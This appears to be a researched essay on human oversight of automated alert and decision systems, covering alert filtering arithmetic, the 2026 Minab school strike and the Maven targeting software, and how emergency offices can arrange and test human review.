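Suppose that 6 of the control centre's 240 alerts an hour are real, and that reviewers with 45 seconds for each alert recognise 60 per cent of the real ones. They catch 3.6 real events an hour on average. The centre then installs a stricter filter, which passes 80 alerts an hour, 5 of them real. The reviewers now have two minutes for each alert and recognise 90 per cent of the real ones, or 4.5 an hour. They catch more real events than before, even though the filter discards one every hour.

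The table compares this filter with one that passes equally few alerts but keeps only three of the real ones, and with a larger staff that has no filter.

| Arrangement | Alerts to review per hour | Time for each | Real events among them | Real events caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, no filter | 240 | 45 seconds | 6 | 3.6 |
| Three reviewers, filter keeps five real events | 80 | 2 minutes | 5 | 4.5 |
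| Three reviewers, filter keeps three real events | 80 | 2 minutes | 3 | 2.7 |
| Eight reviewers, no filter | 240 | 2 minutes | 6 | 5.4 |

Let k be the share of real events that the filter keeps. The filter helps when:

k × share recognised with more time > share recognised in a hurry

Here k has to exceed 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, so the filter must keep more than four of the six real events. A filter that met this threshold last year may fall below it in a storm unlike any in its training data. The reviewers would see no sign of the change, because they would still receive 80 alerts an hour and have two minutes for each.

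The gain also depends on how much the extra time helps reviewers. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, eight extra seconds made people's own answers only about five percentage points more accurate. If having two minutes instead of 45 seconds raised the control centre's recognition rate only from 60 to 65 per cent, its reviewers would catch 3.25 real events with the better filter, fewer than without one. An office should therefore measure how much a slower pace helps with its own alerts before giving up any real ones to slow down.

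Counting events also treats them as equally serious, although the filter might keep five flooded car parks and discard one flooded campsite. But the count leaves out a benefit of filtering, since reviewers with more time should approve fewer false alerts. If hurried reviewers approve 5 per cent of the 234 false alerts, they send out about 12 crews an hour needlessly. If reviewers with more time approve 2 per cent of the 75 that pass the filter, they send out one or two.

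### Who examines what the filter removed

The better filter removes 160 alerts an hour, including one real event. Reviewing the other 80 takes three reviewers 160 of their combined 180 minutes. In the remaining 20 minutes they could examine ten of the removed alerts, chosen at random. They would have only about a 6 per cent chance of picking the real one, so the sample would rarely save anybody.

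The centre could, however, use the sample to measure how well the filter works. In a week at this rate, reviewers would examine 1,680 removed alerts, of which about 10 would be real. If the filter were discarding three real events an hour instead of one, about 32 would be real. A single day's sample would contain one or two real events with the better filter and four or five with the worse one, which is too small a difference to rely on. Reviewers would also overlook some real events, so the count would be a little low.

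None of this is possible if the software deletes the alerts it filters out. A better model is the industrial practice of "shelving", which the IChemE Safety Centre defines as hiding an alarm temporarily, with a control such as a time limit that brings it back. ABB lists targets that include fewer than 30 shelved alarms and no unauthorised suppressions. An emergency office could likewise record which rule removed each alert, who approved the rule, and when it expires.

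Someone not on the shift should be in charge of the sample, because busy reviewers will drop it first. That person should also compare calls from the public with the alerts. A call about a real flood may show that the filter discarded an alert about it, or that the system never raised one.

### What the other remedies hide

The simplest filter is a higher threshold. It removes the weakest alerts, and if these include the first signs of a developing event, reviewers learn of it later. Fewer alarms can also leave operators less aware of what is happening in the plant. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth, and organisations struggle to do this while preserving that awareness. Some of the lost information can go on an ordinary display.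 For example, ABB recommends that normal events such as "pump stopped" should not raise alarms, but an operator may still want to see them.

Ranking keeps every alert on the list, but three reviewers who take two minutes per alert will examine only the top 90 of the 240 in an hour, and in a long storm they may never reach the other 150. International standards base an alarm's priority on how serious the consequences are and how long the operator has to respond. A list ordered by probability alone could put a car park that will almost certainly flood tomorrow above a campsite that may flood in twenty minutes. Ranking also stops working if too many alerts have high priority, and ABB's presentation cites Milford Haven as an example of this danger.

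Software can group alerts by cause, so that forty gauges reacting to one cloudburst appear as a single entry. This saves a great deal of reading without dropping any location, but the software has to identify the cause correctly. At Three Mile Island, many early alarms followed from the shutdown of the turbine and reactor. A program that grouped them all under "turbine shutdown" would have shortened the list a lot, but it might have included the sump alarm too, making the leak even harder to notice. Reviewers should be able to open a group, and any alert that the supposed cause doesn't explain should be listed separately.

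When software handles minor alerts automatically, people never see them. One report of a gas smell may need only a standard reply, but twelve from the same street need a crew, and nobody will notice the pattern if software closes each report separately. A daily count of closed alerts by place and type would reveal some of these patterns. The people left with the harder cases may also become worse at noticing faults in the automation. Hou and colleagues cite research which found that operators who only monitor an automated system detect failures more slowly than those who do the task themselves.

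Adding staff would catch the most events in the example, because reviewers would not have to discard any alerts. But the centre would need five extra reviewers during the storm, all trained beforehand. Dividing the alerts among eight people also makes it easier to miss a connection. If one reviewer sees a falling reservoir, another a wet road below the dam and a third a broken gauge, each may close their alert as minor, even though the three together point to a failing dam. A supervisor who reviews no alerts herself can watch for such connections. Extra staff can also let managers put off repairing a sensor that raises hundreds of false alerts.

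Acting more slowly works when the organisation decides how many cases to take on. Building inspectors can condemn fewer houses a day, and commanders in the 2026 war with Iran had far more control over the pace of targeting than a duty officer has over a flood. Waiting can harm people the reviewer never sees, such as families who stay in an unsafe house because it has not been inspected yet. Still, an organisation that can slow down has a weak excuse for approving serious harm without examining each case.

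### Whether AI filtering lowers the workload

AI could filter, group or summarise alerts, and its sellers can reasonably argue that this would leave people more time for each decision. Ambulance clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues in 2026 thought AI might improve triage accuracy and coordination, but feared it would disrupt their workflow. Earlier research cited in the same paper found that emergency staff often disregard tools that seem cumbersome or slow. The researchers recorded what clinicians expected but did not measure workload, so these fears are a reason to test a product on the job but do not show that it adds work.

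An AI system can also add a stream of alerts. The cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen, most of them false, gave dispatchers something extra to watch during calls they were handling. The trial's results on recognition don't show how much effort that took. Emergency managers who already watch several platforms may have the same problem if a new product has its own screen.

In the control centre, the filter saves time only if its 80 alerts replace the original 240. If the reviewers have to watch both sets, they have 320 items an hour and about 34 seconds for each, 11 seconds less than before the centre bought the filter. Even if they aren't required to watch both, reviewers who don't trust the filter might spend ten seconds glancing at each of the 160 alerts it removed. That would take about 27 minutes an hour, more than the 20 they have to spare.

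A supplier's claim that its product removed two thirds of alerts doesn't show that staff have less work. Before and after installing the product, an office should count the items each person opens per hour on every screen, including the filter's own warnings and explanations. It should compare hours with similar numbers of incoming alerts, since a quiet month would lower the count even if the product had no effect. It should also track how many real events staff catch, because a filter can reduce their workload by removing alerts about real events.

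## The strike on the school in Minab

American commanders chose the pace of their strikes at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. The war began on 28 February, and their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Hindustan Times, or about one every 86 seconds. One of the buildings they hit was Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military's target database listed the site as part of a naval base.

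The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public knows about decisions inside the military mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Satellite images and the school's website provide firmer evidence about the site.

### How a school stayed listed as a naval base

In satellite images from 2013, the school building stands inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and it had three public entrances and a sports field, according to Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* adds that satellite images showed its coloured walls as early as 2018. The IRGC's navy still used other buildings on the same block, which the legal forum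 Just Security describes as a lawful military target.

American records did not keep up with these changes. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the supposed naval facility seemed to have become a school, and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting from the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the site several times but never updated the database. A letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), also describes the analyst's note, but it relies on press reports and so is not independent confirmation.

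The database at the centre of the system, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the strike's target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

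The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence went up, and would already have shown a separate building with coloured walls. The wrong label was a more important error than the age of the imagery. Newer pictures would have helped only if somebody had examined them closely enough to question that label.

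### The missiles and the dead

Officials involved in the internal investigation told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, the Hindustan Times reports. The Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video, open sources and interviews, refers more cautiously to at least one American missile. In March President Trump suggested that Iran might be to blame because it also had Tomahawks. Several munitions experts told CNN that Iran has none (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

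Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's early April count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The Iranian Red Crescent gave 175, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Reuters had not independently confirmed any of these figures. The prosecutor's count is the easiest to check because it divides the dead into categories, but it too comes from an official of a country at war with the United States.

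### What Maven does and what staff expected

The software at issue is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Staff can use it to plan a strike within minutes, which used to take hours or days. Albergotti (2026) explains in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out details such as fuel and munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

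Accounts differ on how much the software contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed site such as the Minab base would probably have come from a list compiled over decades. Both accounts could be true if the software selected or ranked entries from that older list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that available reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that people have final authority over what to strike and when.

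According to officials cited by Bloomberg, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If they took the lack of a flag as a sign that the record was sound, they were wrong to do so without knowing whether Maven could detect such problems. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame, the Hindustan Times reports.

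Palantir's statement does not rule out over-reliance, because people can rely too heavily on software that works as its makers intended. It also does not explain why the staff expected something else. They may have misunderstood their training, or perhaps nobody told them what Maven checked.

A source told Bloomberg that after the attack Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, looking for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify it. Such a check therefore seems to have been technically possible, although no published test shows how well it works. If Maven had no access to the tool that held the analyst's note, the check could have found the school only from another source, such as recent imagery or the public internet.

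### Three accounts of the cause

In March Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told him that analysts had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than the existing human-led process.

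That argument is weaker than the evidence about the analysts. His sources describe a procedure in which people recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and software compares old and new images only if a reviewer notices an anomaly. Nobody has established whether anyone requested that comparison for Minab. A language model that only summarised the target's file would probably have repeated the wrong label.

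CNN's July report attributed the failure to senior officers. Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) relays CNN's claim that these officers received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's three unnamed sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" because they did not want to delay the lists. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

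As described, the alerts concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify this building as a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, it would not have made Minab stand out, and staff may have grown used to clicking past it. But a commander who knew that much of the list relied on old intelligence could still have postponed every target that nobody had rechecked.

Bloomberg's September report, which drew on officials involved in the internal investigation, described several failures that people could have prevented. The officials cited flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, over-reliance on AI and cuts in civilian-protection staff. They also said that the administration's order for an overwhelming air assault had left less time to finalise targets.

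This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's on one point. Bloomberg's officials say staff wrongly expected software to flag old intelligence, while CNN's sources say software did flag it. Maven may not have been the platform that carried the alerts, or senior commanders may have seen warnings that the staff below them did not. Better alerts would help prevent a repetition if staff never received a warning, but would do little if commanders dismissed the warnings they had.

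All three accounts agree that the military relied on outdated information, and public satellite images support this. The claims about expediency and over-reliance are less certain, since they depend on a few unnamed people who may have reasons to blame somebody else or a machine. Readers also cannot tell whether the news organisations spoke to some of the same people.

### What people along the chain could have changed

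Different people in the process knew different things, so "human error or AI error" describes it poorly. In 2019 an analyst reportedly recognised the school and made a note of it. It is unclear whether the analyst could also correct the target database, or knew that the note would not reach it. The people who reviewed the site later had further chances to change the entry.

Managers could have known that the database was unreliable. The Decoder notes that in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Until the replacement was ready, managers could have required someone to copy important notes into MIDB by hand, which would have been tedious but needed no new technology.

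The staff who prepared the list in 2026 could have found the school with a web search. Albergotti mentions that it even appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings. If each search took five minutes, checking a thousand targets would take about 83 hours, or a little over one eight-hour day for ten people and about two working weeks for one person. Focus.ua, citing Bloomberg, reports that Centcom's civilian-protection team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from it examined the Minab site before the strike. Across the Pentagon, cuts had reduced such teams by about 90 per cent.

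Real searches would often take longer, and staff would have to make them without revealing the target list. Still, by this calculation, the number of targets alone does not seem to have made a basic check impractical. The 86 seconds was the average interval between targets struck, and many people had worked on the list beforehand. The senators' letter says the administration spent weeks planning the war. Time may have run short if commanders added many targets near the end, which would fit what officials told Bloomberg about the order for an overwhelming assault.

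American forces had better safeguards in earlier years, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). They drew on several intelligence sources, had teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirmed that a target was a lawful military objective before approving a strike. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting.

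Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the same newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. A shortage of trained staff can explain slow work, but not why commanders struck buildings that those staff had not had time to check, especially since the buildings would still have been there a few days later.

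The people who approved or launched the final strike may have had the least chance of noticing the mistake. Albergotti writes that reviewers without older images for comparison would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Someone who received only a label and coordinates would have had even less reason, so that person's approval would have added little protection.

The military could have made the same error without AI. In 1999, according to Straight Arrow News, outdated maps and poor intelligence work led the CIA to supply wrong targeting data for an airstrike, which hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. At Minab, the outdated record and the unlinked note both predated the AI-assisted campaign.

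But the software may still have contributed to the strike. Software that speeds up planning lets commanders attack more places in a day, and unless they add reviewers, each place gets less attention. Some staff also seem to have believed that Maven was running a check that it was not. Commanders set the pace and managers decided how to train the staff, so they could have prevented both problems without changing the software.

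The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares the target list with public map services and sends discrepancies to a person. Such a program might well have caught the school, which had appeared online for years. But it would help only if someone had the authority and time to remove a flagged target, and commanders did not override the flags when in a hurry.

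### The United Nations finding

In September 2026 an independent UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported to the Human Rights Council on two American strikes of 28 February. One was the attack on the school. The other scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 people. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks", the Hindustan Times reports. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The report is not binding, but prosecutors in international courts could eventually use its evidence.

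In the law of war, "indiscriminate" covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, so it can apply to guided missiles as well as to weapons scattered over a wide area. Lawyers can dispute whether it fits a strike on a building that the attackers wrongly took for a military one. The answer depends largely on what the attackers knew and what they did to check, since the law requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

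Public evidence suggests that verification was feasible. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that recent satellite images clearly showed a school, with play areas and sports fields, and that nothing suggests anyone was using the building for military purposes. CNN's report that a warning was set aside, if accurate, would also bear on what commanders knew. Human Rights Watch says that a government responsible for violating the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation, investigate possible war crimes by its own forces, and prosecute where appropriate.

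### The American response and the withheld report

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. NPR (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in the first week of the war that American forces "never target civilian targets" and that the Pentagon was investigating. In June Trump said that "mistakes are made" in war. A month later he conceded that old intelligence or an American error might have led to the strike, but suggested, without giving evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

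Military officials seem to have known much more early on. The first two stages of the usual damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated American responsibility, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN article based largely on three unnamed sources. Analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence in a third stage, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. The sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and said Centcom had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching attacks.

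A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon's investigation, by a general from outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted findings in April. The official said the review had taken longer since then because it had to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is plausible given the history of the database entry, but it does not explain why Congress could not see the findings as they stood.

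By October, officials were telling reporters that the report had been nearly complete for months. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, says that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon maintained publicly that the investigation was continuing. It had apparently still not released the report by 4 December 2026.

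Members of Congress have tried to force the release of the investigation's final report. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has a provision with a similar aim. The Pentagon could delay the House deadline by saying that the investigation is still under way.

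## Arranging and testing human review before the next crisis

Some staff at US Central Command reportedly believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence. They could have tested this before the war by adding a few outdated records to a practice target list and checking whether Maven flagged them. Emergency offices can test their reviewers in much the same way, but first they have to decide what the software may do without a person's approval.

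### Four arrangements

Software can act alone, act unless someone stops it, act only after someone approves, or only inform. In an office with one person on duty, the most important difference is what happens when nobody responds.

| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | The action goes ahead at once | Earthquake alerts to phones |
| Acts unless stopped | The action goes ahead after a set delay | Sending an ambulance to a suspected cardiac arrest |
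| Acts only after approval | Nothing happens | Issuing an evacuation order |
| Only informs | Nothing happens, and no proposed action is waiting | Showing expected water depths on a map |

How to arrange human review depends on how much time there is, how easily people can reverse the action, how much harm each kind of error does, and whether the reviewer has a source to check the data against. Without one, her approval only adds delay.

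Earthquake alerts should go out without human review. If an alert could reach a town ten seconds before the strongest shaking, an eight-second review would leave people two seconds to get under a table. The reviewer would also see only the seismometer readings that the software had already used. A false alert would frighten most people and take up a minute of their time. People still control the system by setting the alert threshold and the checks for faulty seismometers beforehand. The same reasoning would not justify automatically closing a city's bridges for a day.

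Ambulance dispatchers have minutes instead of seconds, and they can question the caller. Sending an ambulance is easy to reverse, while failing to send one may kill the patient. The software could therefore send an ambulance to a suspected cardiac arrest unless the dispatcher stops it, subject to any legal duty of oversight. As the Copenhagen figures showed, this would add few ambulance trips. Moving a call down the queue is more dangerous, so a person should have to approve it. If the city has only one ambulance left, sending it could also lead to a death, so the dispatcher should have to approve that too.

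An evacuation order is hard to reverse once families are on the road, and people can die if it is issued wrongly or not issued when needed. A river flood often leaves hours to check the gauge, the road and the nearest hospital, so the order should wait for an officer's approval. But this safeguard fails if the only officer is on the telephone. The county could arrange for the request to pass to a second person after three minutes, and for the software to send a "get ready to leave" message if neither answers.

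People may judge more freely when software informs them without recommending an action. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research in which people over-relied on an aid more when it recommended a specific action than when it supported their own analysis. The officer might think harder about a map of water depths than about a button marked "Evacuate", though using the map would take her longer.

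Any office that lets software act unless someone stops it should measure how long its staff take to understand an alert and cancel the action. If the software waits 60 seconds and the typical dispatcher needs 90, the software is in practice acting without human control.

### Decisions to keep away from software

SAPEA advises crisis managers to use something other than AI in four situations: when a decision trades off one group's interests against another's, when it depends on local knowledge that data cannot capture, when the crisis is unlike any in the training data, and when the work depends on trust and empathy.

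Suppose an official can save a town by opening a floodgate that will flood a farming village. Software can estimate the depth of water in each place. The academies argue that software should not choose between the two places, because values such as fairness are too abstract to formalise and software cannot take part in the democratic argument that settles conflicts over them. They also question whether AI has any mandate to make or support such a choice. That last objection would still apply if the software predicted every consequence perfectly. The warning about new crises, by contrast, concerns what models can do now, and the academies concede that models are getting better at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar weather extremes.

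The academies take the idea of a "moral operational design domain" from the literature on human control. The term means the range of situations in which a system both can and ought to operate. An office might write that the floodgate software may estimate water levels everywhere, may recommend openings that flood only empty land, and must never recommend one that floods homes.

Such a boundary is harder to keep than to write down, because if the software counts damage in money, an expensive suburb will look more worth saving than a poor village before any official has compared the two. Officials who want to make the trade-off themselves have to approve the measure of damage as well as the final choice.

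### Calculating what review adds

Human review can make a decision worse, even when the decision belongs with people. Suppose a system produces 200 outputs and 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, but they also overturn 5 per cent of the 180 right ones. They correct ten errors and introduce nine, so 19 remain. At two minutes each, the reviews take nearly seven hours and reduce the total by one error. If the reviewers caught 80 per cent of the wrong outputs and overturned only 2 per cent of the right ones, about 8 errors would remain.

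| | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Total overrides | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Catch 50%, overturn 5% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| Catch 80%, overturn 2% | 16 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 7.6 |

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and w the share of right outputs that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors when:

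e × c > (1 − e) × w

This assumes a yes-or-no output, where overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one. A reviewer choosing among five grades of damage may replace one wrong grade with another.

If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong, review reduces errors only when reviewers catch wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn right ones. The required ratio rises as the software becomes more accurate. If only 4 of the 200 outputs are wrong, the better reviewers in the table would leave 4.7 errors, more than the 4 there would be without review. An office that buys a more accurate system should therefore test its reviewers again, even if they passed before.

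The count treats all errors as equal, but they seldom are. If the 200 outputs are fire alerts, each correct alert that a reviewer overturns is a real fire that no crew is sent to. At the costs given for the hilltop cameras, the weaker reviewers would save $20,000 by preventing ten wasted trips and lose about $1.8 million by ignoring nine fires. Even the better reviewers would do far more harm than good. At the hospital, where each kind of error costs $2 million on balance, the weaker reviewers would come out $2 million ahead and the better ones nearly $25 million ahead. The county should let its staff cancel hospital evacuations, but it should not let them cancel fire crews merely because they doubt an alert.

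### Testing the reviewers

An office can calculate all this only if it knows how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch and how many right ones they overturn, and few offices seem to know. One gap SAPEA lists in current crisis tools is that nobody consistently tests human approval under stress.

The most direct test is to plant errors in an exercise. Staff work through a replay of an old storm in which some of the outputs have been altered, with the usual number of people on duty and the telephones ringing. The exercise should include plenty of correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It should also include floods for which the software shows no warning banner and a camper's call is the only clue, to test whether staff act without an alert.

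Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, because people in an exercise expect tricks and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. When Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues designed an experiment on car prices for *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), their model was right 98 per cent of the time and its rare mistakes were hard to detect, so they distorted some of its input data to produce clearer ones. An office can partly avoid this problem by replaying mistakes its own system has made.

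A small test also gives only a very rough estimate. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 100 planted errors, so a small office may need to combine results from several exercises or share exercises with neighbouring offices.

In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of real cases without seeing the software's output or her colleague's decision. This uses real errors, and nobody on shift has to know which cases are in the sample. But two reviewers who use the same outdated map will agree and both be wrong. High agreement can also arise by chance. If two people each approved 90 per cent of outputs at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of them. When reviewers disagree, the office has to find out what happened before it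 can say who was right.

Recording whether the reviewer opened the reading or photograph behind an output is more useful than recording how long she took. Review times are easy to log but hard to interpret, because a quick approval may reflect experience or carelessness, and a slow one may include a break. A photograph she never opened cannot have affected her decision, though a record that she opened one doesn't show that it was the right one.

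Managers may look first at the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, but the table shows that it can be badly misleading. The weaker reviewers override 9.5 per cent of outputs and the better ones 9.8 per cent, and both figures look ideal for a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Yet the weaker reviewers leave 19 errors and the better ones about 8. A very low rate is also ambiguous. Staff may be approving everything without reading it, the software may be right nearly every time, or staff may have noticed errors and kept quiet. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that requiring a long justification for departing from a recommendation makes disagreement burdensome, and staff may gradually stop disagreeing even when they have good reasons.

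### Comparing the team with the software alone

The office should run the software alone on the same cases, and let staff judge some of them without it. Otherwise it may credit the reviewers with an improvement that came from the software. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives figures from a task in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, people with AI 69 per cent, and AI alone 73 per cent. A manager who compared only the first two figures would see 14 fewer errors per hundred cases, but would miss that people with AI made four more errors per hundred than the AI alone.

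In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, most of them with older, non-generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI when the AI was better. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. The overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately, which left open the possibility that newer systems had solved the problem.

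Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, so if results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35, with a plausible range from 0.18 to 0.52. The earlier analysis had put that loss at 0.23, so generative AI apparently had not removed it.

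The newer figures need some caution. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Picking the better of two performers after seeing their results also favours whichever one was lucky, so part of the loss may be a statistical artefact. The results varied a great deal between experiments. The analysis also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, although many flood and dispatch systems are still of these kinds. The 2024 analysis is closer to those systems, and its results point the same way.

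Defenders of review often argue, plausibly, that the reviewer is there for situations that no longer resemble the training data, so average accuracy in ordinary cases is beside the point. But the evidence is discouraging. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than AI alone on such unfamiliar cases in three tasks. This is weak evidence about a duty officer who can phone the campsite for information the software lacks, but better evidence about one who only looks at the same screen again.

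In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference, but the result still suggests an arrangement an office could test. The software would watch forty gauges, which no person can do, while the officer would phone people by the river and ask about the road, instead of giving a second opinion on readings the software has already processed.

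### Remedies for weak review

If tests show that reviewers miss too many errors, the remedy depends on why they miss them. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow an output without consulting available evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they follow the output even after seeing that evidence. A log of which photographs each reviewer opened can help distinguish the two. An officer who never opened the photograph of the road needs a reason or an opportunity to look at it. An officer who opened it, saw a clear road and still reported the road as blocked may trust the software too much, and showing her more photographs may not help.

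Warnings about errors can make people check more. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a software dashboard. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, which participants could discover only by opening the applicants' records. Some participants received only basic instructions. Others also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check the ratings. Another group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

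In the first task, people who had read the warning opened about 15 pages of detailed records on average, compared with 8 for those with basic instructions. Those reminded of their responsibility opened about 10, but chance could explain the difference from the basic group. Neither message measurably improved the choices. Every group picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest one. In the second task, the clear increase in checking was in transcripts of a chatbot interview, where the planted errors were not visible. The warned participants still rated their own decisions more highly. An office that tried such a warning and then asked its staff how well it worked might therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

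Older experiments on responsibility had conflicting results. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy, but not when they had to answer for other parts of the task. Kupfer and colleagues cite work in which people did better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. They also suggest that participants in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so an extra reminder may add little. A sign on the duty officer's desk saying "You are responsible" is therefore a poor substitute for a test, though a supervisor who regularly reviews her decisions with her might have more effect.

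Explanations of an AI's output have had mixed effects. Matschak and colleagues asked 200 people online whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right half the time. A random half of the participants also saw which features of the car, such as its age, had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. Over the twelve cars, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

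Participants who found the AI's reasoning clearer followed its advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In a statistical model of their answers, finding the reasoning clearer was directly associated with fewer harmful changes. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible, and both of these were associated with more harmful changes. Only the explanations were randomly assigned, so these associations may not be causal. Participants who received explanations made slightly more harmful changes than those who did not, but the correlation was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

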